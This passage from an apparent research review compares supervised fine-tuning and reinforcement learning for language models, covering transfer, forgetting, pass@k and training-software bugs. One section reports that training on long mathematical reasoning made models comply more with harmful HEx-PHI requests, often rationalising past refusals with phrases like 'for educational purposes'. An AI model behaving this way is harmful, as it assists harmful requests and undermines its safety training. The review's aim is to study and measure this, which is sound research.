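| None (base model) | 77.8 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning | 95.1 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Final solutions only | 82.4 | 48.3 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 74.8 | 38.4 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 91.5 | 53.0 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

The NuminaMath solutions are short and sometimes skip steps. Training on them lowered every score in the table, even in mathematics, and cut the LiveCodeBench score to 20.4%. Several earlier studies of SFT's generalization, including Wu and colleagues' work on DFT, used data from this collection, so their SFT baselines may have been unnecessarily weak.

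Quality may not be the only difference, because a Qwen3 model wrote the better solutions and its style may suit another Qwen3 model. But InternLM2.5-20B, which comes from a different developer, showed the same pattern. Its LiveCodeBench score was 17.6% before training, 17.9% after training on the final solutions and 3.9% after training on NuminaMath.

The Countdown result suggests that transfer comes partly from learning a procedure. The game involves almost no mathematical knowledge, but its solutions show how to try an approach, check it and backtrack. Training on them improved Qwen3-14B-Base more in mathematics and science than training on real mathematics problems with only the final solutions. InternLM2.5-20B gained less than a point on MATH500 from the same Countdown data, perhaps because it had too little mathematical knowledge to apply the procedure.

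Model size had a similar effect. After eight passes on long reasoning, a 1.7B Qwen3 model scored slightly lower than its base version on MATH500 (56.2% against 58.9%) and clearly lower on GPQA Diamond (9.4% against 14.3%). Its MATH500 answers had grown from 1,700 tokens to more than 18,000 by the second pass. On one number theory problem, it wrote dozens of times that it would check the same three candidates, until it reached the limit. Weak models thus copied the length of the reasoning but missed most of its benefit, although the same model's MMLU-Pro score rose from 22.0% to 33.7%.

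Instruction following did not always recover, even in larger models. IFEval scores ended at 46.9% for InternLM2.5-20B, down from 51.1%, and at 42.3% for IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, down from 55.2%. The loss in instruction following that Huan and colleagues reported seems to depend on the model as well as on the length of training.

### Harmful requests after training on mathematics

Training on long reasoning also made the models more willing to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues used HEx-PHI, a set of 300 such requests, and counted an attack as successful when GPT-4.1 gave the answer the worst of five ratings. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the results were:

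| Training data | Successful attacks | Answers that talk their way past a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Final solutions only | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Long reasoning | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The two datasets had the same problems and final solutions, so the mathematical content cannot explain the difference between 23.3% and 53.7%. The last column comes from a program that looks for stock phrases, such as "for educational purposes". Across checkpoints of the model trained on long reasoning, this measure correlated with the attack success rate at 0.979. The two could have risen together for other reasons, so the correlation is weak evidence about the cause.

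Ren and colleagues suggest that long reasoning teaches a model to persist until it gets past an obstacle, and that the model then treats refusal as another obstacle. The experiment used base models without later safety training. It also had no RL arm, so it can't show whether RL on mathematics would weaken refusals less.

### A partial comparison with RL

Most of Ren and colleagues' experiments show what SFT can do under good conditions but don't establish whether it beats RL. An appendix adds a GRPO run with the same base model, problems and number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond (63.3% to 51.2%) and AIME 2024 (66.0% to 19.7%).

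The comparison was uneven because SFT learned from full solutions by a 32B model, RL had only the final answers, and the researchers did not match total compute. The RL run may also have been poor, since Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% on AIME 2024 with GRPO from the same base model, although they used different problems.

### Matching the number of solutions

Even on the same problems, RL samples several solutions per problem, while SFT usually uses one. Hou and colleagues studied how much of RL's better transfer this difference explains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 problems from the DAPO dataset and tested it on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics, including science, medicine, planning and questions in Chinese. GRPO with eight rollouts per problem raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8 out of 100.

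They drew the SFT data from two models. One was Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and the other was the RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B itself. In the small datasets, each solvable problem had one correct solution. For the large ones, they looked up how many correct and incorrect rollouts each problem had received during RL and collected the same numbers. Average scores outside mathematics were:

| Source of the SFT data | About 15,000 examples | About 138,000 examples |
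|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

With the larger budget, SFT on the RL-trained model's outputs equaled RL's 43.8, and the mixture scored 0.6 points higher. That lead is about one standard error of the difference, and each method had only one training run. When Hou and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the 90/10 mixture scored 41.3, below RL's 42.5, and a 50/50 mixture did best with 42.6. The evidence supports equal performance more than an advantage for SFT.

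Each large dataset has 138,264 examples, of which 98,641 end in a wrong answer, and SFT trained the model to reproduce these too. Training on only the 39,623 correct examples gave a score slightly below RL's. Wrong solutions may help because much of their reasoning is sound. Qwen3-32B rated the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of a sample of wrong solutions, and another model did so in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 wrong solutions with new correct ones made no clear difference (43.4 against 43.7), but that is only a tenth of the wrong solutions, too few to show that they are generally as useful as correct ones.

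The gain did not come from extra computation alone, since transfer was worse when Hou and colleagues trained for several passes on fewer solutions with about the same compute. This appears to contradict Ren and colleagues, who found repetition more useful than new examples. The difference may be due to the solutions. Ren and colleagues' model had to learn a long style of reasoning from a larger model, which may take repetition, while the RL-trained model's solutions were already close to what Qwen2.5-7B would generate. The large datasets also repeat problems, each time with a different solution.

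As with HaluEval, the answer format may exaggerate the gap between the methods. The SFT model trained on the small dataset from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro and 0.8% on its variant MMLU-Pro+. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. These two benchmarks account for more than 70% of RL's lead over that SFT model. On the other ten benchmarks, RL averages 44.7, the SFT model 41.7 and the base model 37.5, so RL still transfers better, but its lead over the SFT model is three points rather than nine.

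Matching RL with SFT still required an RL run. Every SFT dataset that matched RL included outputs from an RL-trained model, and the RL run also determined how many solutions each problem received. Training on the stronger model's data, without any RL outputs, gave only 36.7 even with the full dataset. A developer could use this approach to transfer the benefits of a completed RL run to a fresh copy of the base model.

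### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues propose that larger datasets help because they contain more of the unusual ways to solve a problem. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution, such as factoring, symmetry or proof by contradiction, and found 138 in total. A few methods are very common, but most are rare. The rollouts sampled during RL covered 137 of them. The SFT dataset from the RL-trained model covered 132 with eight solutions per problem, but only 101 with one.

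To test whether rare methods matter, the researchers built another dataset from the RL-trained model's solutions, without the rare methods. The model trained on it used rare methods less often on MMLU-Pro, 455 times rather than 550, and far fewer of those uses led to a correct answer, 40 rather than 108. The training data therefore affected which methods the model used outside mathematics, and how successfully it used them. But the paper gives no overall scores for this model, so the experiment does not show how much of RL's transfer depends on rare methods.

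A proof for a very small transformer in a simplified setting gives one possible mechanism. Each problem has K correct answers, which stand for different methods, and the SFT data contains one of them far more often than the rest. SFT strengthens each answer according to its frequency in the data. If a method made up at most 1/K of the examples, the SFT model is right at most half the time on new problems that only that method can solve. RL rewards every correct answer equally, so it learns all K equally and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/K³.

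The proof assumes conditions that favor RL. All K answers start equally likely, and the update uses the exact average reward, whereas GRPO learns only from the few solutions the model samples.

### When RL on mathematics still transfers better

The original finding of weak transfer holds for SFT as many developers would first try it, with one solution per problem from a stronger model and a single pass over the data. Ren and colleagues reproduced it after one pass, and Hou and colleagues reproduced it with one solution per problem. Poor solutions or a weak base model can make transfer even worse, and training longer then helps little or not at all. These results do not show that SFT on mathematics cannot transfer.

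The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies on-policy training as the key to transfer, whether the training signal comes from RL or supervised learning. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) provides some support for this. It adds on-policy sampling to SFT, and the resulting models outperformed those trained with ordinary SFT in mathematics, programming and general reasoning.

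Hou and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well, since outputs from a model closely related to the one being trained transferred better than those from a stronger model. But transfer cannot require on-policy data, because Ren and colleagues trained their 14B model only on solutions from another model, and it still gained about 20 points in science and 18 in programming. They obtained similar results with solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

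## Why reinforcement learning often preserves more of the original model

Training a neural network on a new task can damage abilities it already had. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have studied it since the late 1980s. The drop in instruction following after SFT on mathematics is one example. Large models rarely lose an ability completely, but a developer who fine-tunes a chatbot on medical questions does not want it to get worse at programming or at refusing harmful requests. Several groups found in 2025 that RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT, but they disagree about why.

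### Forgetting at equal performance on the new task

A model can avoid forgetting by barely learning, so a fair comparison must account for how much each model learned. Shenfeld and colleagues plotted accuracy on the new task against average accuracy on older tasks for many training runs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use (choosing the right software call). They also trained OpenVLA, a 7B robot model, to pick up a can in a simulator. To measure what the models had kept, they tested the language models on six benchmarks covering areas such as general knowledge, common sense and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. The RL runs used a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty.

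RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on older ones, while SFT models that reached the same accuracy had lost much more. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop on older tasks. In chemistry and tool use, SFT preserved some older abilities at moderate accuracy on the new task, but lost them quickly as accuracy rose further. SFT on chemistry had the same trade-off at 3B, 7B and 14B parameters, so using a larger model did not avoid it.

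The mathematics result may overstate the lasting damage from SFT, because training lasted only one or two passes over solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Ren and colleagues saw other abilities dip early in this kind of training and later recover, at least in larger models. But a change in answer format doesn't explain the whole difference between SFT and RL. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared each model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the original model's, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. The RL model scored 0.94, and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56.

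### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. They needed hundreds of training runs, so they used a small image classifier. They first trained it to recognize clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many sets of answers were equally right. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

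The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on prompts from the new task. In the toy task, a curve fitted to KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and RL and two versions of SFT with different labels all fell on that curve. Changes in the network's parameters predicted forgetting much less accurately, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. For the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71. KL divergence is also practical because a developer can measure it without testing every older ability.

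A small example shows how two equally accurate models can lie at different distances from the original. Suppose that a model gives one wrong answer, A, and two right ones, B and C, with these probabilities:

| Answer | Original model | Right answers in their original ratio | SFT on C alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| B (right) | 30% | 75% | 0% |
| C (right) | 10% | 25% | 100% |
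| KL(new‖original) | 0 | 0.92 | 2.30 |

If the new model keeps the ratio of B to C, each right answer becomes 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely, so the divergence is ln 2.5, or 0.92. SFT on C alone makes C ten times as likely, so the divergence is ln 10, or 2.30. Both models always answer correctly, but the SFT model is much further from the original.

These figures average over the new model's outputs. The forgetting measurements used the opposite direction, KL(original‖new), which averages over the original model's outputs. In the example, that divergence is infinite for both new models because they never give answer A. A real model would keep some probability on every answer. If each excluded answer kept 1%, KL(original‖new) would be 2.09 for the model that preserves the ratio and 3.25 for the one trained on C. In the toy task, KL(new‖original) predicted forgetting about as well as KL(original‖new),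 with an R² of 0.93.

RL tends towards the closer solution because it reinforces right answers that the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, when the reward is 0 or 1, discarding the wrong samples leaves the distribution with the smallest KL(new‖original) among all those that are always right. Under idealized conditions, repeated policy-gradient steps also lead to the closest fully correct policy that the model can represent. Neural networks do not generally meet these conditions, so for them the theorem describes only a tendency. In practice, RL might favor B further because the model samples it more often, but a model that gave only B would still have a divergence of 1.20, well below 2.30.

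Two controls support the view that the choice of outputs matters more than the loss function. In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate ideal labels, which were always correct and otherwise as close as possible to the original model's. SFT on these labels forgot less than RL. SFT on outputs from an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. SFT can therefore preserve as much as RL with the right data, but that data is hard to get. Nobody can calculate the ideal labels for a language model, and the second control needed a completed RL run.

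### Fresh samples or learning from failures

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives on the chemistry task to test whether RL limits forgetting because it uses fresh samples from the model or because it learns from wrong answers. 1–0 Reinforce, which ignores wrong answers, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, which learns from wrong answers but uses fixed outputs from elsewhere, caused forgetting similar to SFT's. They concluded that on-policy sampling protects the model from forgetting.

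In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with other models and tasks. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the Countdown number game, then tested it on the other tasks as well as on mathematics and two safety datasets. The SFT examples were correct answers from a 70B Llama model. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points; a negative drop is an improvement.

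| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
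| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

REINFORCE is a simple policy-gradient method, used here without a baseline. Wrong answers received a reward of 0, so the model did not learn from them, yet it still forgot little. The model usually learned less with REINFORCE than with GRPO, which may partly explain why it forgot little. But for Qwen on Countdown, REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT and lost nothing on other tasks, where SFT lost 29 points. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

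To limit forgetting, the samples had to come from a fairly recent version of the model. SFT on the original model's own correct answers still caused substantial forgetting. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers before each pass over the prompts, SFT caused little or no forgetting and was at least about as accurate as SFT on the 70B model's answers. Repeated filtered fine-tuning may therefore give much of RL's protection against forgetting with less sampling.

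It is surprising that training on the original model's answers failed, because Shenfeld and colleagues' proof implies that those answers should be the ideal training data. A dataset with a few answers per prompt covers very little of what a language model could write, so it may train the model to favour those particular texts. The toy classifier had only ten possible labels, so a dataset could represent the ideal distribution well. SFT also needed a high learning rate to match RL on the new task. A lower rate reduced forgetting, but accuracy stayed lower even after more passes over the data.

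RL can forget less than SFT even though its direction of KL divergence, unlike SFT's, does not penalize a model for missing kinds of output in the data. Chen and colleagues simulated both methods with bell curves. When a single curve had to move from old knowledge to a new task, RL lost slightly more of its overlap with the old knowledge than SFT did, 0.70 against 0.64. When the model had separate curves for the old knowledge and the new task, RL moved the new curve and left the old one almost intact, while SFT also drew probability away from the old one and lost 0.12 of the overlap. They argue that language models resemble the second case because they already contain many kinds of behavior.

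### Leaving some prompts alone

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven visual question-answering tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its best level on each task by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark outside the sequence, SFT lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly to 48.3%. SFT on all seven tasks at once still lowered it to 33.2%, so the damage did not come only from learning the tasks one after another.

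This comparison did not control for how much each method learned on the new tasks. SFT raised the score on questions about pathology images from 21.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO raised it to 41.3%. SFT also used a learning rate ten times as high. The model trained with ReMax, another RL algorithm, lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro, so on-policy sampling does not guarantee that a model keeps its earlier abilities.

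Shenfeld and colleagues say this work attributes RL's advantage to learning from negative examples, but the June 2026 version attributes it to selective updates. GRPO doesn't update on prompts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, while SFT pushes the model towards the reference answer on every prompt.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Lai and colleagues showed that prompts the model could not solve eventually made RL training worse, but that experiment measured training accuracy, not forgetting. When they removed such prompts in advance, training took less computation, but forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. REINFORCE without a baseline keeps reinforcing answers to prompts the model always gets right, yet it caused little forgetting, which also counts against part of the explanation.

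### How style can cause errors

These experiments don't show how learning correct answers to a new task could produce wrong answers to an old one. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) derives one mechanism mathematically. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct answers to 2 + 2. If an SFT teacher always writes "four", SFT trains the model to prefer "four" too, whereas a reward for correctness treats all three answers equally.

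Their model has two possible meanings, such as yes and no, each with several wordings. It scores every wording based on features of the prompt and outputs the one with the highest score. SFT and RL change the scores for meaning in the same direction, but SFT also raises the score of the wording the teacher uses most. If the teacher uses one wording for most "yes" answers but varies its wording more for "no", SFT can give that "yes" wording a high score on any prompt that resembles the new task. The model may then output it on an old prompt whose right answer is "no".

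Liang and colleagues prove that SFT can temporarily introduce errors in this way, even if the model had learned the old task perfectly and every new example is correct. RL introduces none under the same conditions, which include exact gradients and a model that starts with no preferences about wording. SFT's errors disappear if training continues long enough with small steps. In simulations with very large samples, the gap between SFT and RL vanished when the teacher used all wordings equally often.

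This explanation is compatible with the one based on KL divergence. In the earlier example, B and C could be two wordings of the same answer, and training only on C would move the model further from the original without improving accuracy. The analysis covers only single-word answers from a simple linear model, so it shows that style alone can cause forgetting, but not how much style contributes to forgetting in language models.

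### Equal distance, unequal forgetting

Distance from the original model does not always predict forgetting. Chen and colleagues report that the relationship found by Shenfeld and colleagues "does not always hold" in Chen's experiments. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Retention is the average share of its original TruthfulQA and MMLU scores that the model kept.

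| Training | GSM8K | Drift | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | – | – |
| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 0.00956 | 1.001 |
| Aggressive SFT | 42.0% | 0.01093 | 0.826 |
| On-policy distillation from the aggressive SFT model | 46.6% | 0.01092 | 0.952 |
| RL | 47.2% | 0.01098 | 0.990 |

In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) starts an answer, and another model (the teacher) writes the continuation that the student learns from. The teacher was the damaged SFT model, but the student surpassed it on all three benchmarks. The aggressive SFT model, the student and the RL model had drifted almost equally far from the original, but the SFT model had forgotten much more than the other two. Nie argues that forgetting depends on whether the model trains on text it would write, as well as on how much the model changes.

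This is weak evidence against the KL result because the study used one very small model and measured drift by comparing the words in sampled answers, not the probabilities the models gave them. The study also shows that SFT does not always cause forgetting, since mild SFT improved GSM8K performance more than RL did, with no average loss on other tasks.

### What RL itself forgets

Most of these comparisons measure abilities outside the training task. RL can also lose abilities within it, even when the set of prompts never changes. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, tracked success rates on individual problems during training. For each problem, they recorded the best success rate so far and calculated two averages:

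Attained gain = best success rate so far − initial success rate

Unrecovered loss = best success rate so far − current success rate

The net improvement is the gain minus the loss, so the average can rise even when the model has become less reliable on many problems. Random variation makes the best of several measurements too high, which inflates both the gain and the loss, but this affects every method in the comparison.

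The cause is how RL selects its training data. As the model changes, different prompts produce a mixture of right and wrong answers, and the model samples different solutions, so early successes drop out of training. To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues collected successful solutions from RL runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and subject. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming, for example, the loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. The original order also produced larger gains during training, but final accuracy was lower in four of the six cases.

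Shuffling isn't possible during a live RL run because it would require solutions from the future. Shen and colleagues instead stored past successes and added an SFT loss on some of them at each RL step, favoring problems that the model had recently found difficult. This technique is called replay. Qwen3-8B-Base gave these results on competition mathematics:

| Training | Accuracy | Pass@64 | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
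|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 34.4% | 68.8% | 28.2 | 17.5 |
| RL with replay | 41.3% | 75.5% | 22.1 | 4.5 |

Replay reduced the unrecovered loss in seven of eight settings. The exception was a puzzle in which letters stand for digits. There, standard RL stopped improving early and reached 31.8%, compared with 58.6% with replay, so it had little to forget. Once the model stopped sampling correct answers to a problem it had previously solved, RL could not teach it the solution again.

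A KL penalty is a less reliable remedy than replay. Its reference is usually the model before RL, so it doesn't specifically protect skills acquired during training, and it also restricts useful changes. In mathematics, a KL penalty left more unrecovered loss than replay. In programming, where the original model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts, the penalty preserved most of that ability.

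### On-policy training from demonstrations

Many developers have good example answers but no reward that can score new ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a way to train on-policy from such examples, called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). The same model acts as both student and teacher. One step works as follows:

1. The student sees only the prompt and writes an answer.
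2. The teacher sees the prompt and an expert's example answer, with an instruction to write its own response.
3. At every token of the student's answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's, so it changes gradually during training. No separate reward is necessary, but the method has an implicit one:

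r(y) = log π(y|x, example) − log π(y|x)

An answer earns a high reward if the model is more likely to give it after seeing the example. The student learns from the example without having to copy its wording.

The method works only if the teacher performs well and stays close to the original model. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems without an example and 100% with one. With an example, its KL(new‖original) was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the examples with SFT.

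On tool use, chemistry and medical questions, SDFT learned the new task better than SFT and preserved more of the model's older abilities. DFT, the reweighted form of SFT described earlier, forgot less than ordinary SFT but more than SDFT. When one model learned all three tasks in sequence, SDFT maintained its performance on the earlier ones, while SFT lost much of it whenever training moved to the next task. Training the student on a fixed set of the teacher's answers worked less well than SDFT, so a good teacher alone did not explain the improvement.

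SDFT can also teach new facts. The researchers tested this with Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had not seen during pretraining. The model trained with SDFT answered 89% of direct questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% for SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98% and SFT scored 80%.

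The difference was especially large when the training examples did not include reasoning. The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that writes out long reasoning, on medical answers without a chain of thought. SFT shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7%, with responses averaging 4,180 tokens.

SDFT needs about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time, although it samples only one answer per prompt. It also depends on how well the model can learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry, SDFT was worse than SFT with a 3B model, but four points better at 7B and seven at 14B. The student sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text", which made sense only for a teacher that had seen the example. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevented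 this. It was also hard to use SDFT to teach a model to write out its reasoning if it did not normally do so, because that requires a large change in its behavior.

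## How a first stage of imitation changes what reinforcement learning can do

When SFT comes before RL, it largely determines which answers RL can reinforce. It can teach the model solutions it would almost never produce otherwise, but it can also narrow the range of solutions the model generates during RL.

### The chance of a useful group

If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts per prompt, the chances are:

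| Success rate | At least one success | Both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 57.0% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 7.7% |

If SFT raises the success rate from 1% to 60%, useful groups become about 13 times as common. At a 99% success rate, useful groups are as rare as at 1%, but by then the model has little left to learn from the problem.

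Average accuracy can be the same whether or not GRPO has a signal to learn from. A model that always solves half of its training problems and never solves the rest has an accuracy of 50%, but GRPO learns nothing because no group contains both correct and incorrect answers. If the model instead solves every problem half the time, its accuracy is still 50%, but 99% of its groups are mixed.

Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, used SFT and then RL to train Qwen3.5-9B as a coding agent that repairs machine-learning programs into which another AI agent had inserted bugs. On 22 test programs with one bug each, the original model fully repaired 3. After SFT on about 3,100 successful repairs, mostly by stronger models, it repaired 11, and after RL it repaired 16. SFT mainly taught the agent to use its tools reliably, while RL made it better at finding the bugs.

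SFT made the same agent worse at other programming tasks before RL made it better. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues from real software projects, the share it resolved fell from 24.3% to 18.3% after SFT and rose to 33.0% after RL. The mix of tasks also mattered. Agents trained in both stages on only easy repairs ended at 17.0%, and those trained on only hard ones ended at 22.0%, both below the original model. The experiment didn't include an agent trained with RL alone, so we can't tell how much of the final result depended on SFT.

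### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

A model that fails on its first attempt may succeed on its hundredth. Pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, measures this wider reach. Researchers usually draw n samples for each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 256 samples are correct, pass@1 for that problem is 0.8% and pass@128 is 75%.

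Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves each problem in a test 2% of the time, and RL raises the rate to 90% on half of the problems and cuts it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards, including Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32B base model scored about nine points higher than its RL version with 128 attempts. In a separate RL run, pass@1 on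 the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 gradually fell.

They concluded that RL had made the model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. Almost all the AIME 2024 problems that an RL model solved were ones the base model could solve. The base model also gave a high probability to the RL model's solutions, although this test covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

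A model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. The curves crossed in the same way in programming, where guessing is unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Reduced variety in the RL model's answers explained only part of the result. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes outputs more varied, helped the RL model slightly but did not close the gap.

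Other researchers dispute the conclusion. *ProRL* (2025) argues that longer RL training expands what a model can solve. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, treat the matter as unsettled. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* cites studies that assess the reasoning as well as the final answer and reach more favorable conclusions about RL.

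The results from shorter and longer runs may be compatible. RL cannot reinforce a solution that never appears among its samples, but each update changes what the model samples, so a solution too rare to find at the start may become common enough to find later. Yue and colleagues left open whether larger runs would overtake the base model, and their comparison of RL algorithms used only 2,000 training problems. Their evidence is strong for the models they tested, but it doesn't establish a limit on RL in general.

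### What a teacher's solutions add

SFT on another model's solutions does not have the same restriction. Yue and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was well above the base model's for every k, so SFT had both made the model more reliable and expanded the range of problems it could solve.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, added a third model, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which had RL on top of that SFT. They gave each model 640 attempts at 60 AIME problems. SFT raised pass@k substantially, but the later RL did not raise it further. After each stage, the model solved some problems its predecessor had not and failed some that its predecessor had solved. This is evidence against the strong claim that a trained model solves only a subset of what its predecessor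 could. The three models come from different developers, so they differ in more than the training method. The 8,192-token limit on answers may also have hurt models that reason at length.

A small amount of SFT can be enough to extend what RL can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* first sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems the model could barely solve and those it could not solve at all. It then ran SFT on a teacher's solutions to the ten easiest problems from each group, followed by GRPO on problems chosen to match the model's current level. It repeated this cycle three times with each of five models.

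Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points, a much smaller loss than some Yue and colleagues reported. The method changed both the demonstrations and the choice of RL problems, so we cannot credit the gain to the 60 taught problems alone.

The effect of RL also depends on what the demonstrations teach. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes experiments on artificial reasoning tasks in which SFT taught either separate basic skills or whole worked solutions. When the tasks were changed, models performed well after RL only if SFT had taught the basic skills. One explanation is that a model can learn through RL to combine skills in new ways if it has already learned those skills through SFT.

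### Mixing the stages, and two software errors

If SFT supplies solutions and RL refines them, it seems natural to do both at once. Several methods from 2025 do so, and researchers call them mixed-policy methods because they learn from the model's own answers and an expert's together:

- LUFFY adds an expert's solution to the model's own rollouts in GRPO.
- ReLIFT alternates RL with SFT on problems that the model fails.
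- SRFT combines an SFT loss and an RL loss in every batch.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of an expert's solution and lets it write the rest.
- HPT uses SFT when every rollout fails and GRPO otherwise.

Developers of mixed-policy methods reported better results than with SFT followed by RL. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found that much of this advantage came from weak SFT baselines, which they traced largely to two errors in widely used training software.

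The more damaging error was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. When a batch is too large for a GPU's memory, DeepSpeed divides it into smaller parts, adds up their gradients and updates the model once. To save more memory, it can keep the optimizer, which calculates the update, in the computer's main memory. With this setting, DeepSpeed copied only the first part's gradients to the optimizer and dropped the rest without warning. With a batch of 64 examples split into eight equal parts, the model would have learned from only 8 of them. The error entered DeepSpeed in September 2024, and its maintainers have since accepted a correction.

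The other error was in how OpenRLHF, a training program, averaged the loss. It took the average within each part of a batch and then averaged those averages, although the parts contained different numbers of tokens. If one part has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 with an average loss of 1, the true average is 1.1. The program would calculate 1.5, because it gives each token in the smaller part nine times as much weight as each token in the larger part.

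Limozin and colleagues corrected the errors separately and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version. They used about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. These are average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro:

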